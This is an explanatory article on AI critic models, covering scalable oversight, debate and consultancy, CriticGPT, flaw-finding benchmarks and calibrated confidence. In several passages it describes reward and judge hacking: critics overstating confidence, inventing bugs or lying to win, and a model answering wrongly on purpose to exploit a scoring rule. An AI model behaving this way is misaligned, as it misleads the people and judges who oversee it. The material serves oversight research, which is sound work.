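# AI critic models: how they should review and debate other models' answers

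## What critic models are and what they are for

A critic model is an AI model, nearly always a large language model in current work, that reads another model's answer and reports any flaws it finds or says that it found none. Suppose a user asks one model for a short program that averages a list of numbers, and the model writes one that divides the sum of the numbers by the length of the list. A second model reads the program and reports that it fails on an empty list because it divides by zero. Someone then has to decide whether the program is correct, and so whether to believe the second model.

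The objection is right here, and anyone who can run the program can confirm it in a few seconds. If the program began with a line that returns zero for an empty list, the same objection would be a false alarm. If the user had promised that the list would never be empty, the objection would be true but unimportant. The critic could use the same words in all three cases, and a judge who can neither read nor run code would have only those words to judge by.

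### Roles and uses

The model that wrote the program is the proposer, though some papers call it the generator, or Alice. The model that examines the program is the critic, its written assessment is the critique, and the person or model that reads both and gives the verdict is the judge. One model can fill several of these roles. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained single models to answer, criticise and revise, and divided the work into separate tasks. Applied to the averaging program, the main ones look like this:

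| Task | Input | Output | The averaging program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Question | Answer | The program itself |
| Critiqueability | Question, answer | Yes or no | Yes, it has a flaw |
| Critique | Question, answer | Critique | It fails on an empty list |
| Helpfulness | Question, answer, critique | Yes or no | Yes, the objection is valid and useful |
| Conditional refinement | Question, answer, critique | New answer | A program that handles an empty list |

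A model may recognise that an answer has a flaw and still be unable to name it. The written critique matters because the judge has nothing to test if the model says only that a flaw exists. Critiques also cover omissions. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

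A critique can help a person evaluate an answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI critic for code that quotes passages and comments on each. In one example, the task was to write a function that opens files only inside a directory named "/safedir". The proposer's program checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT quoted the check and explained that a user could get around it with a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) or with a directory whose name begins the same way. It also recommended a safer function.

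A critique can also help determine a training reward. The judge reads the answer and the critique, and its verdict becomes the proposer's reward. Users don't need to see the critique. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about their work at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first answer once the model is deployed.

The third use is revision. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, give the example of an assistant that is asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and recommends an app. They ask the same model to identify what was harmful in its reply, and it answers that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When asked to rewrite the reply, it warns against the idea. Bai and colleagues repeat the cycle with different principles and train a model on the final versions.

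In this kind of revision, the critic does not have to persuade a judge. McAleese and colleagues therefore distinguish self-correction, which aims to improve the answer, from work that aims to improve the assessment of the answer. If a critic invents a bug, a proposer that acts on it may spoil a good program, and a judge who believes it gives a wrong verdict. McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

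### Why the judge needs help

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker supervisors reliably check the work of stronger AI systems. Researchers define it more or less broadly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) defines the problem as supervising systems more intelligent than humans. McAleese and colleagues include any method that helps people evaluate model output correctly, even if it only helps a programmer find a bug they could find alone but probably would not. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not understand the science cannot give the model useful feedback on the report.

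*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can contribute. In the easiest cases, the person can demonstrate the right behaviour and the model can imitate it. In harder ones, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good performance. In still harder ones, the person cannot judge the result even with an explanation, because a flaw may be too subtle to detect unaided. Critics are for this last group. Saunders and colleagues state the assumption that makes critics useful there, which is that assessing the help is easier than assessing the answer. They note that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. The judge of the averaging program does not have to think of every possible input, because the critic names one and the judge can try it.

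The assumption can fail. A critique may itself be too hard to assess, or it may have flaws that another model would need to point out, and those objections may be flawed too. Irving and colleagues proposed continuing this exchange as a debate, in which two models argue before a judge until the judge can decide.

A more capable judge would ease the difficulty, but the most capable systems have no stronger supervisor. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect developers to use an existing model as the judge when they train its successor, so they deliberately choose a judge with less potential than the proposer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider fast human judgement hopelessly impractical for long tasks, where a single attempt can run to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models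 process). Automatic tests are not enough either, because much of what people want from a model is what Brown-Cohen and Kenton call fuzzy. For example, a test can show that code runs without showing that another programmer could maintain it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, distinguish weak judges that lack information from those that have it but lack the skill to use it. If a judge has not read the article a question is about, a critic can help by quoting the article. An unskilled judge needs reasoning in steps small enough to follow, which is harder to supply. A judge that does not know what division by zero does would need this kind of help with the averaging program.

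AI assistance also shifts part of the problem of supervision to the AI supervisor. Bai and colleagues say that the supervisor's abilities must grow in proportion to those of the system it supervises, and that it must remain aligned with the goals its developers intend. Both conditions apply to a critic because it is also a model.

### Rewards and how models exploit them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a larger training process today,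 and associates it above all with style and preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human judges with an AI judge. Bai and colleagues, who introduced the method under that name, had a model compare pairs of answers against about ten written principles, then trained a preference model on the results. They used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. In a more direct version from 2026, Kenton and colleagues used the judge's verdict on each answer as the reward.

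In both methods the model learns from a stand-in for quality. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in the stand-in instead of doing the task well. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits the judge's weaknesses, such as a bias toward long or confident answers. If the judge of the averaging program tends to trust confident comments, the proposer can raise its score by adding a comment that the code handles every edge case, without fixing the failure on an empty list. Kenton and colleagues list sycophancy (pleasing the other party at the expense of accuracy), bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that faulty rewards encourage. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that RLHF will teach models merely to sound truthful where annotators cannot tell true outputs from false ones.

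A critic gives the judge counterarguments to the proposer's answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this matters most for wrong answers, because approving one teaches the proposer that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Even so, the proposer would have little to learn from if the critic talked the judge out of most right answers. Training can push a critic in that direction by rewarding it whenever the judge rejects an answer. The critic then has its own incentive to hack the judge, since it gains as much from defeating a correct answer as from exposing a wrong one.

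### Debate, consultancy and discussion without a judge

Some versions of debate before a judge assign each model an answer to defend. In proposer-critic debate, one model gives an answer and the other assesses it. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the answer, and describe it as closer to a verifier than to an advocate.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single model, the consultant, argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions without an opponent. The researchers assign it the wrong answer half of the time. They designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person depends on one expert who knows more than they do and cannot be trusted. Actual RLHF doesn't instruct models to defend falsehoods, but it may reward them for doing so. With the averaging program, the judge must think of the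 empty list alone, since a consultant defending the program would not help its case by mentioning it.

Forcing the consultant to argue for falsehoods also makes consultancy fairly easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper. Open consultancy instead lets the consultant choose its answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds double consultancy, in which the judge sees arguments for both answers but neither side can reply to the other. Comparing this with debate isolates the value of rebuttal. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) identifies the same structure as consultancy in ordinary use, where a person has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

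The word "debate" has a different meaning in research on multi-agent debate, where several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and no judge decides who is right. In an example from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, copies of a model work out how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answers 225 and another answers 595. They read each other's working, and after two exchanges both give 595, which is correct.

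*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes this process as consensus-seeking, and in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) the models choose the final answer by majority vote. Even a component called a judge does not always mark the difference, since the one in *Learning to Break* (2023) only determines whether the models have reached a consensus and can stop.

The two arrangements fail in different ways. In multi-agent debate, the model that noticed the empty list may give way to the others, and the group then agrees on a faulty program. Debaters before a judge never have to agree, but the judge may mistake the more impressive side for the better-supported one. Success in multi-agent debate is therefore weak evidence that a judge would benefit from a critic.

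### Getting noticed without misleading

A critique does no good if the judge overlooks it or cannot follow it, and it can do harm if it overwhelms the judge into overturning a correct verdict. Critics should therefore be designed to make real flaws easy to notice and understand while moving the judge only as far as the evidence warrants. *Empirical Progress on Debate* sets a similar aim for debaters, whose arguments should ideally help people make calibrated decisions, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right.

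The critic of the averaging program could write that edge cases may deserve some attention, but a hurried judge would overlook this. It could claim in bold capitals that the program contains a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw, the kind of language Brown-Cohen and Kenton report from their own critic. Or it could quote the line that divides by the length of the list and explain that the program crashes on an empty list because the length is zero.

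The quoted line is vivid because it gives concrete detail that a judge can check, whereas the announcement in capitals is vivid only through emphasis. Removing the capitals and the adjectives would leave the evidence unchanged. Without the quoted line and the input, the judge would have to take the critic's word. Elasky and colleagues draw a corresponding distinction for judges, who can treat a critique as a claim to verify or as testimony to summarise.

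A detailed criticism can still be false. A critic can invent a line number, or quote a line correctly but misdescribe what it does, and a judge who doesn't check may believe the claim more because it is precise. If a critic says a program crashes on an empty list, a judge who can run the program can test the claim, but other judges have only the critic's word. A critic can use emphasis honestly to show the reader of a ten-comment critique that a crash matters more than a badly chosen variable name, but this works only if the critic reserves emphasis for serious flaws.

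McAleese and colleagues describe a case with two critiques. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and the other raises two minor quibbles and contains no errors. Which is more useful depends on the judge. A judge who checks each point will get more from the first, because it identifies the serious bug and the false claim does little harm. A judge who takes critiques on trust may act on the false claim too. Researchers describe this tension in terms of precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, the share of real flaws that the critic reports.

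Designs differ on how honest the critic must be. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare theirs to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie, provided that the proposer's first answer comes out correct and aligned. That reasoning covers only critiques used solely in training, because a programmer who reads a critique before putting code into use needs it to be true. Even within training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider their critic's surface-level attempts at persuasion perhaps the most pressing limitation of their work. They curbed those attempts by limiting the length of its critiques, but Kenton and colleagues concede in the 2026 paper that this limit can keep a critic from explaining a flaw with enough nuance and clarity.

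## Finding real flaws without inventing false ones

### The parts of a critique

A full critique of the averaging program would quote the line that divides by the length of the list and claim the program can crash. It would give the empty list as an input that causes the crash, rate the flaw as serious, and conclude the program is incorrect. It helps if the judge can check these parts separately, because a critic can get some right and others wrong.

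The quotation shows the judge where to look. This suits flaws in one place, but McAleese and colleagues note that bugs in real software can be spread over many lines, a case they did not investigate. When the flaw is an omission, there is no line to quote, so the critic would do better to quote the instruction that the answer ignored.

A critic's claim has to be specific enough for a judge to check whether it is true, such as "the program crashes on an empty list" rather than "the program could be more robust".

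A reason or test connects a critic's claim to the evidence. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for writing olympiad proofs in which the verifier must explain every issue it lists. But explanations can be plausible and still wrong. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which is about finding software vulnerabilities, more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some had instructions to attack the finding. A single practical test refuted it. Where a test is possible, the critic should therefore supply one, including the input and expected result.

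A severity rating shows the judge how much a flaw matters. The olympiad system separates critical errors from justification gaps, which are steps that a proof asserts without enough support, and its developers admit that a minor gap may just be concise writing. The right rating also depends on what the answer is for. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that an error that is acceptable in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in production. CriticGPT sometimes gets severity wrong. It correctly identified the security hole in the "/safedir" program, but it also warned of "unintended vulnerabilities" because the program opened files only for reading, a warning that McAleese and colleagues acknowledge was overstated.

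The verdict should follow from the flaws listed. Three badly named variables don't make a program incorrect, but one confirmed crash may, and a judge who has confirmed it doesn't need to check the other comments. A verdict that the answer is sound is harder to check because there is no flagged passage to inspect, though the critic can at least list the inputs it tried.

### False alarms, nitpicks and base rates

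A false alarm is a reported flaw that doesn't exist. Papers also call it a hallucinated bug or a fake problem. A nitpick is a true but unimportant complaint. If a program has four bugs and a critic makes five comments, three of which correctly describe different bugs, its precision is 60% (three of five comments) and its recall is 75% (three of four bugs). A researcher who counts nitpicks as flaws will report higher precision than one who doesn't.

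Researchers also apply these measures to whole answers, asking only whether the critic flagged the answer as flawed. Precision then depends heavily on how many of the answers are flawed to begin with. Take an imaginary critic that catches 80% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and give it 1,000 answers:

| | 20% of answers flawed | 5% of answers flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 200 | 50 |
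| Flawed answers flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Sound answers flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 30% |

In general, if p is the share of answers that are flawed, r the share of flawed answers that the critic flags, and f the share of sound answers that it flags, the critic's precision is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). The critic is the same in both columns, but a judge who learned to trust it on the first set of answers would be wrong about most of its flags on the second. To bring precision back to two thirds, the critic would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of sound answers to about 2%. Improving the proposer therefore makes the critic's job harder, and a test set with a higher share of flawed answers than users encounter will make the critic look more precise than they will find it.

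Asking a critic for a more thorough review can lead it to report more false flaws. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged correct code to have failed its requirements, and that more detailed prompts could make this error more common.

The balance changes when sound answers are the rare ones. Nie and colleagues consider AI-written solutions to hard research problems, where an expert reads only what the critic lets through. The expert's workload per valid solution found is

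1 + (1 − v)(1 − t) / (v(1 − m)),

where v is the share of solutions that are valid, t the share of invalid ones that the critic rejects, and m the share of valid ones that it rejects by mistake. If 5% of solutions are valid, the imaginary critic reduces the workload from 20 solutions per valid one to about five. It also throws away a tenth of the valid solutions, any of which might have been an important discovery. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on m first and only then try to raise t. For someone reviewing routine code, where most answers are sound, the cost of false alarms is more likely to be wasted time and lost trust.

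### Critiques of summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a critic model could help people find flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting. Paid labellers wrote as many criticisms of each summary as they could. In half of the conditions, they also saw up to eight critiques from a model, ranked by how helpful the model estimated they were, and could adopt one with a click. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing the task honestly, and some from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to detect.

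Labellers with assistance found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%, and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These numbers would look the same if the labellers had accepted whatever the model suggested, so the planted flaws are an important check. Labellers found them 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without. Precision barely fell, with the people who had planted the flaws judging 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones. The largest increase was in minor flaws, though, and the task took people about ten minutes at most, so the results are weak evidence about answers that people cannot evaluate on their own.

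Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models can describe the flaws they detect. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers to the same question. One used the model's estimate of whether each answer had a flaw, and the other used human ratings of how severe a flaw the model could name in each. If the estimate picks better answers, the model is detecting something it doesn't describe.

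The estimate did better on summaries and a logic puzzle, while the named flaws did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap was about the same for large and small models. Part of it may not come from unspoken knowledge of flaws, since a model might recognise the writing style of a labeller who tends to produce poor summaries and mark the answer down without noticing anything wrong in it. McAleese and colleagues later found cases where critics did better. They trained models to detect whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

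### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

Saunders and colleagues trained their critics to imitate critiques written by people. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with RLHF, which required raters who could tell a good critique of code from a bad one. Raters often disagreed about critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code, because they might not know whether an obscure complaint was true or what the critique had missed.

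To solve this, the researchers had contractors tamper with programs that ChatGPT had written. A contractor inserted a subtle bug, described it as if they had caught it in code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Raters then had a known bug to look for, and they agreed with one another more often.

Each rater saw four critiques side by side without knowing who or what had written them, and answered these questions on scales from 1 to 7:

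- whether the critique pointed out the known bug
- whether it missed any clear and severe problem
- whether it contained at least one nitpick
- whether it contained at least one fake problem
- how concise it was
- how good it was compared with the others

Raters score whether a critique contains nitpicks or fake problems on scales where 1 means no, 4 means unsure and 7 means yes. A critique with one invented bug can therefore get the same score as a critique with five, so the scores can't be used to calculate precision in the strict sense, which is the share of reported problems that are real.

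Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a person had already noticed. CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers' shorter critiques, and secondarily to their unfamiliarity with particular libraries. They also think that some people could surely beat the models. The human critiques' one clear advantage was that they contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs.

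The researchers then gave human reviewers a form already filled in with the critic's comments. Reviewers often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. They were no more comprehensive than the critic's own but contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, so the reviewers helped mainly by removing bad comments.

#### The search procedure

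A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off with a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It relies on a reward model trained to predict the raters' overall rankings, and runs as follows:

1. The procedure adds the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to quote some part of the answer and comment on it. The critic writes four alternative continuations.
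2. The reward model scores them, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. The procedure removes the ending from each of the two, adds another quotation marker, and has the critic write four continuations of each.
4. Scoring and continuation repeat until there have been four rounds, which produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques in total.
5. From all 28, the procedure picks the critique with the highest value of reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

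Suppose the length modifier is 0.5. A critique with four quoted passages then gets a bonus of 2 and a critique with two gets a bonus of 1, so the first is chosen unless its reward score is more than 1 point lower. Raising the modifier increases recall but lowers precision, and it doesn't require retraining the critic. The researchers tried settings that averaged two to five quoted passages per critique, with four as the standard. They do not know which setting would be best for training, because testing each one would require a separate, expensive round of data collection. Without the search, CriticGPT made fewer false claims, but on naturally occurring bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of ordinary ChatGPT.

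#### Where the results are weaker

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic clearly helped direct people to worse answers, but about three quarters of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating. Some of those reports may have been true but minor. Even so, the result is roughly what the base-rate example predicts when serious flaws are rare.

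In a test on difficult competition problems, critiques did not significantly help contractors decide which of two programs was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and did not run either program. The researchers had drawn many samples to get correct solutions to problems this hard, and they suspect that a critic with a single attempt could not find the bugs in the incorrect ones.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which plants errors in research papers, explains that this kind of test measures recall but not precision. If a critic objects to a passage that nobody altered, the objection may be a false alarm or may identify a mistake that was already there, and only an expert can tell. Planted errors may also differ from the ones experts care about. In the benchmark's manual audit, 82.5% of the sampled errors were valid, but that figure doesn't measure whether they were important.

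### Scoring a critique automatically

Human ratings are slow to collect, and *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed an automatic alternative called MetaCritique. GPT-4 writes a reference answer and a reference critique, then breaks the reference critique and the critique under test into "atomic information units", the smallest statements that make sense on their own. Precision is the share of units in the tested critique that are factual. Recall is the share of units in the reference critique that the tested critique covers. The overall score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

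Suppose a critic writes that the averaging program crashes on an empty list, that division by zero causes the crash, and that the program gives wrong results for negative numbers. Only the last of these three units is false, so precision is two thirds. If the critique covers two of the four units in the reference, recall is one half and F1 is about 57%.

Sun and colleagues tested MetaCritique on critiques of 100 answers. For critiques written by models, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.89, compared with 0.39 when GPT-4 simply rated each critique from 1 to 7. The comparison is somewhat biased towards MetaCritique because the human scores came from people who used references written by GPT-4 to label units that GPT-4 had already extracted. The correlation therefore tests only the labelling, though separate raters gave the references and the extraction more than 6.5 out of 7.

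Human critiques had the highest precision on MetaCritique's leaderboard, at 83%, but their recall was only 61%. AUTO-J, the best open-source critic, had 76% precision and 71% recall. McAleese and colleagues saw the same pattern in code, where people wrote shorter and more accurate critiques than models did.

Counting units gives a crash the same weight as a badly chosen variable name, and it lets a critic raise its precision with true remarks that identify no flaw. Recall depends on the quality of the reference, and Sun and colleagues concede that it does not suit creative tasks, where many different criticisms could be useful. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses critiques written by people as the reference. It divides the number of matching points by the total number the critic made, so a critic loses precision when it finds a real flaw that the human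 reviewer overlooked.

### Testing critics against errors marked by experts

A more demanding test compares the critic's explanation with an error an expert identified. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, law, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked what was wrong with it. Models received one score for telling flawed solutions from correct ones and another for identifying the same error as the expert.

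On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at naming the flaw. On medical questions, the best model named the expert's error in 80% of flawed solutions, while a single clinician did so in 34%. Several clinicians together might have done better, and the correct labels had come from the judgement of several clinicians.

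The hardest material, which is also the closest to what a judge faces, comes from Recchia and colleagues. They collected arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason, for example by calling it faulty but misidentifying the bug. The best model explained what was wrong with the argument in 40% of cases, compared with a human baseline of 26%. Some of the difficulty lies in the task, since human experts often disagreed about these arguments too. A Claude model also decided whether each explanation matched the expert's, and it may favour some styles of explanation. Still, the result suggests that scoring critics only on their verdicts can hide faulty reasoning.

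Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, ran a similar test on newer models with 888 model-written proofs in university-level mathematics. Experts read each proof to the end, because the earliest mistake is often a slip that does not matter, and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones. This amounts to marking the nitpicks in advance. Another model, which agreed with experts 96.7% of the time, then compared each critic's reasons with theirs. Some of the results, in per cent:

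| Model | Valid proofs wrongly rejected | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 rejected few valid proofs but missed most of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5 caught nearly twice as many flawed proofs but rejected about a fifth of the valid ones. When a rejection counted only if the model's reasons were also right, the share of flawed proofs rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points across all eleven models and settings. Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a model's repeated checks disagreed, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs.

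A verifier trained to predict proof scores could also earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct score while making up the flaws. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes this problem and adds a second check on whether the reported flaws exist.

Nie and colleagues build such a check into the critic itself. Their system, OSVerify, splits a solution into two parts, splits those parts again, and searches for errors in the whole solution and in every piece. The search is meant to catch as many errors as possible, so it produces many false alarms. A validator then repeatedly classifies each proposed error, separately from the others, as not real, minor or substantial. The system rejects the solution if the validator calls any single error substantial often enough.

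This design depends on Saunders and colleagues' assumption that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Nie and colleagues tested this assumption by asking gpt-oss-120b to judge either whole solutions to research-level problems or individual proposed errors. On a scale of how well its judgements separated good from bad, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors.

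While wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid solutions, OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid research-level solutions, compared with 36% for a vote among repeated judgements by the same model. Averaged over the three benchmarks, an expert using OSVerify with that model would have had 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than with voting. The researchers chose the rejection threshold using solutions they already knew to be valid or invalid, but anyone reviewing new work would have to estimate it from a labelled sample. The results can depend heavily on this threshold. On problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, the version built on gpt-oss-120b without further training rejected 70% of invalid solutions under the 5% limit, but none when the researchers allowed no false rejections.

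## Stating how sure the critic is

OSVerify turns repeated votes about an error into a single yes or no, so an expert looking at a rejected solution can't tell whether the votes were close. A critic that writes for a judge can show its doubt by giving each reported flaw a probability. A critic is calibrated if about 70% of the flaws it calls 70% likely turn out to be real, and the same holds for every other probability it states.

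Calibration depends on the answers under review as well as on the critic. If the imaginary critic in the base-rate example gave every flag a 67% chance of being right, it would be calibrated when 20% of the answers were flawed but badly overconfident when only 5% were. A developer who improves the proposer therefore has to check the critic's calibration again.

A critic can also be perfectly calibrated and still tell the judge very little. Suppose three critics report the same 20 flaws, of which 12 are real:

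| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for all 20 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for ten (nine real), 30% for the other ten (three real) | 0 | 0.15 |
| 90% for all 20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

To calculate calibration error, a researcher groups the flaws by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between that confidence and the share of flaws that were real, and averages the gaps, weighting larger groups more. The first critic has no calibration error, but its judge has no reason to check one flaw before another. The second critic also separates likely flaws from unlikely ones, which is called discrimination. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends scores that reflect both qualities, such as the Brier score in the last column, partly because calibration error depends on how the researcher groups the flaws.

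Most research on stated confidence is about models answering ordinary questions. An exception is *A-ProS* (2026), in which critics attach a confidence score to each hint they give a model (the proposer) that has failed a programming problem. On 200 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than the Llama and Codestral critics with both tiers of proposer. But the paper judged each hint by whether the proposer's next attempt passed. A proposer can fail to act on a correct hint, so this doesn't quite measure whether the critic found a real flaw.

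### Confidence and severity

Confidence is how sure the critic is that a flaw exists, and severity is how much the flaw would matter if it did. A critic might be 95% sure that a comment in a program is out of date and 20% sure that the program writes passwords to a log file. Most judges would want to look into the passwords first. If the critic rated both flaws "medium", the judge couldn't tell the likely but minor flaw, which the programmer can just correct, from the less likely but serious one, which someone has to investigate.

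Likelihood and severity are easy to confuse because, in everyday language, "a serious risk" can mean a likely problem or a severe one. A critic can also be right about one and wrong about the other, as CriticGPT was when it overstated the danger of opening files in read-only mode.

### Why exaggeration costs points under the Brier score

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the flaw is real and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. If a critic believes a flaw is 70% likely to be real and states 70%, it loses 0.09 when the flaw is real and 0.49 when it isn't, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it states 95% instead, it loses almost nothing when the flaw is real but about 0.90 when it isn't, and its expected loss rises to about 0.27.

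In general, a critic that believes a flaw has probability p and states q expects to lose

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term comes from uncertainty, which no wording can remove. The second is zero only when the critic states what it believes. Understating confidence raises the expected loss as much as overstating it by the same amount, so stating 45% would also give an expected loss of about 0.27. A score under which an honest report always does best is called a proper scoring rule.

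By contrast, rewarding a critic for convincing the judge can teach it to overstate its confidence. Suppose the judge accepts 60% of the flaws that the critic calls 70% likely and 85% of those it calls 95% likely, and the critic earns one point per acceptance. If the critic is 70% sure of a flaw, its expected reward is 0.60 points for saying 70% and 0.85 for saying 95%, whether or not the flaw is real. Training would push its stated confidence upwards for as long as higher figures won more acceptances.

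Someone also has to establish whether the flaw was real before the Brier score can be calculated. If the judge's verdict is used to decide this, the critic gets its best expected score by stating the probability that the judge will agree with it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method by Damani and colleagues at MIT that gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score of its stated confidence. An honest model with probability p of being right expects p² points, so it also gains by finding better answers. The more common logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit, so a model can sometimes gain by answering wrongly on purpose. A model with an even chance of being right would expect about −0.19 points if it were honest, but would get 0 if it deliberately gave a wrong answer and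 stated zero confidence in it. A critic trained with that penalty could score higher by reporting flaws it knew to be false than by honestly reporting flaws it was unsure about.

A reward that depends on stated confidence can still encourage exaggeration. *SEVA* (2026) describes a model that checks whether sources support a claim. Its reward includes a "calibration term" of 0.15 times the stated confidence when the model is right and −0.10 times that confidence when it is wrong. If the model has probability p of being right, the term's expected value is the stated confidence multiplied by 0.25p − 0.10. The model therefore maximizes this term by claiming complete certainty when it believes its chance of being right is above 40%, and zero confidence when it believes the chance is lower. The term is only part of the reward in *SEVA*, but it does not teach the model to state 70% confidence when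 it believes it has a 70% chance of being right.

### What "probably" means to people and models

Critics often write "probably" or "likely" instead of a number. Psychologists have long asked people what probabilities they attach to such words. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined several of these studies into a table of 115 expressions. On average, people put "likely" at about 66%, "very likely" at 85% and "almost certain" at 92%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a similar set of human ratings to choose a phrase that matches a model's confidence.

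Averages can hide a lot of disagreement. Some people place "possible" near zero and others near 50%. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave eleven probability expressions to 19 models and found that "possible" was the least stable for them too. The models averaged about 51% for it, compared with about 37% for people. They ranked the words in the same order as people do but gave most of them, including "unlikely", somewhat higher probabilities. If a critic uses "unlikely" this way, a reader told that a crash is "unlikely" may think the risk is smaller than the critic meant.

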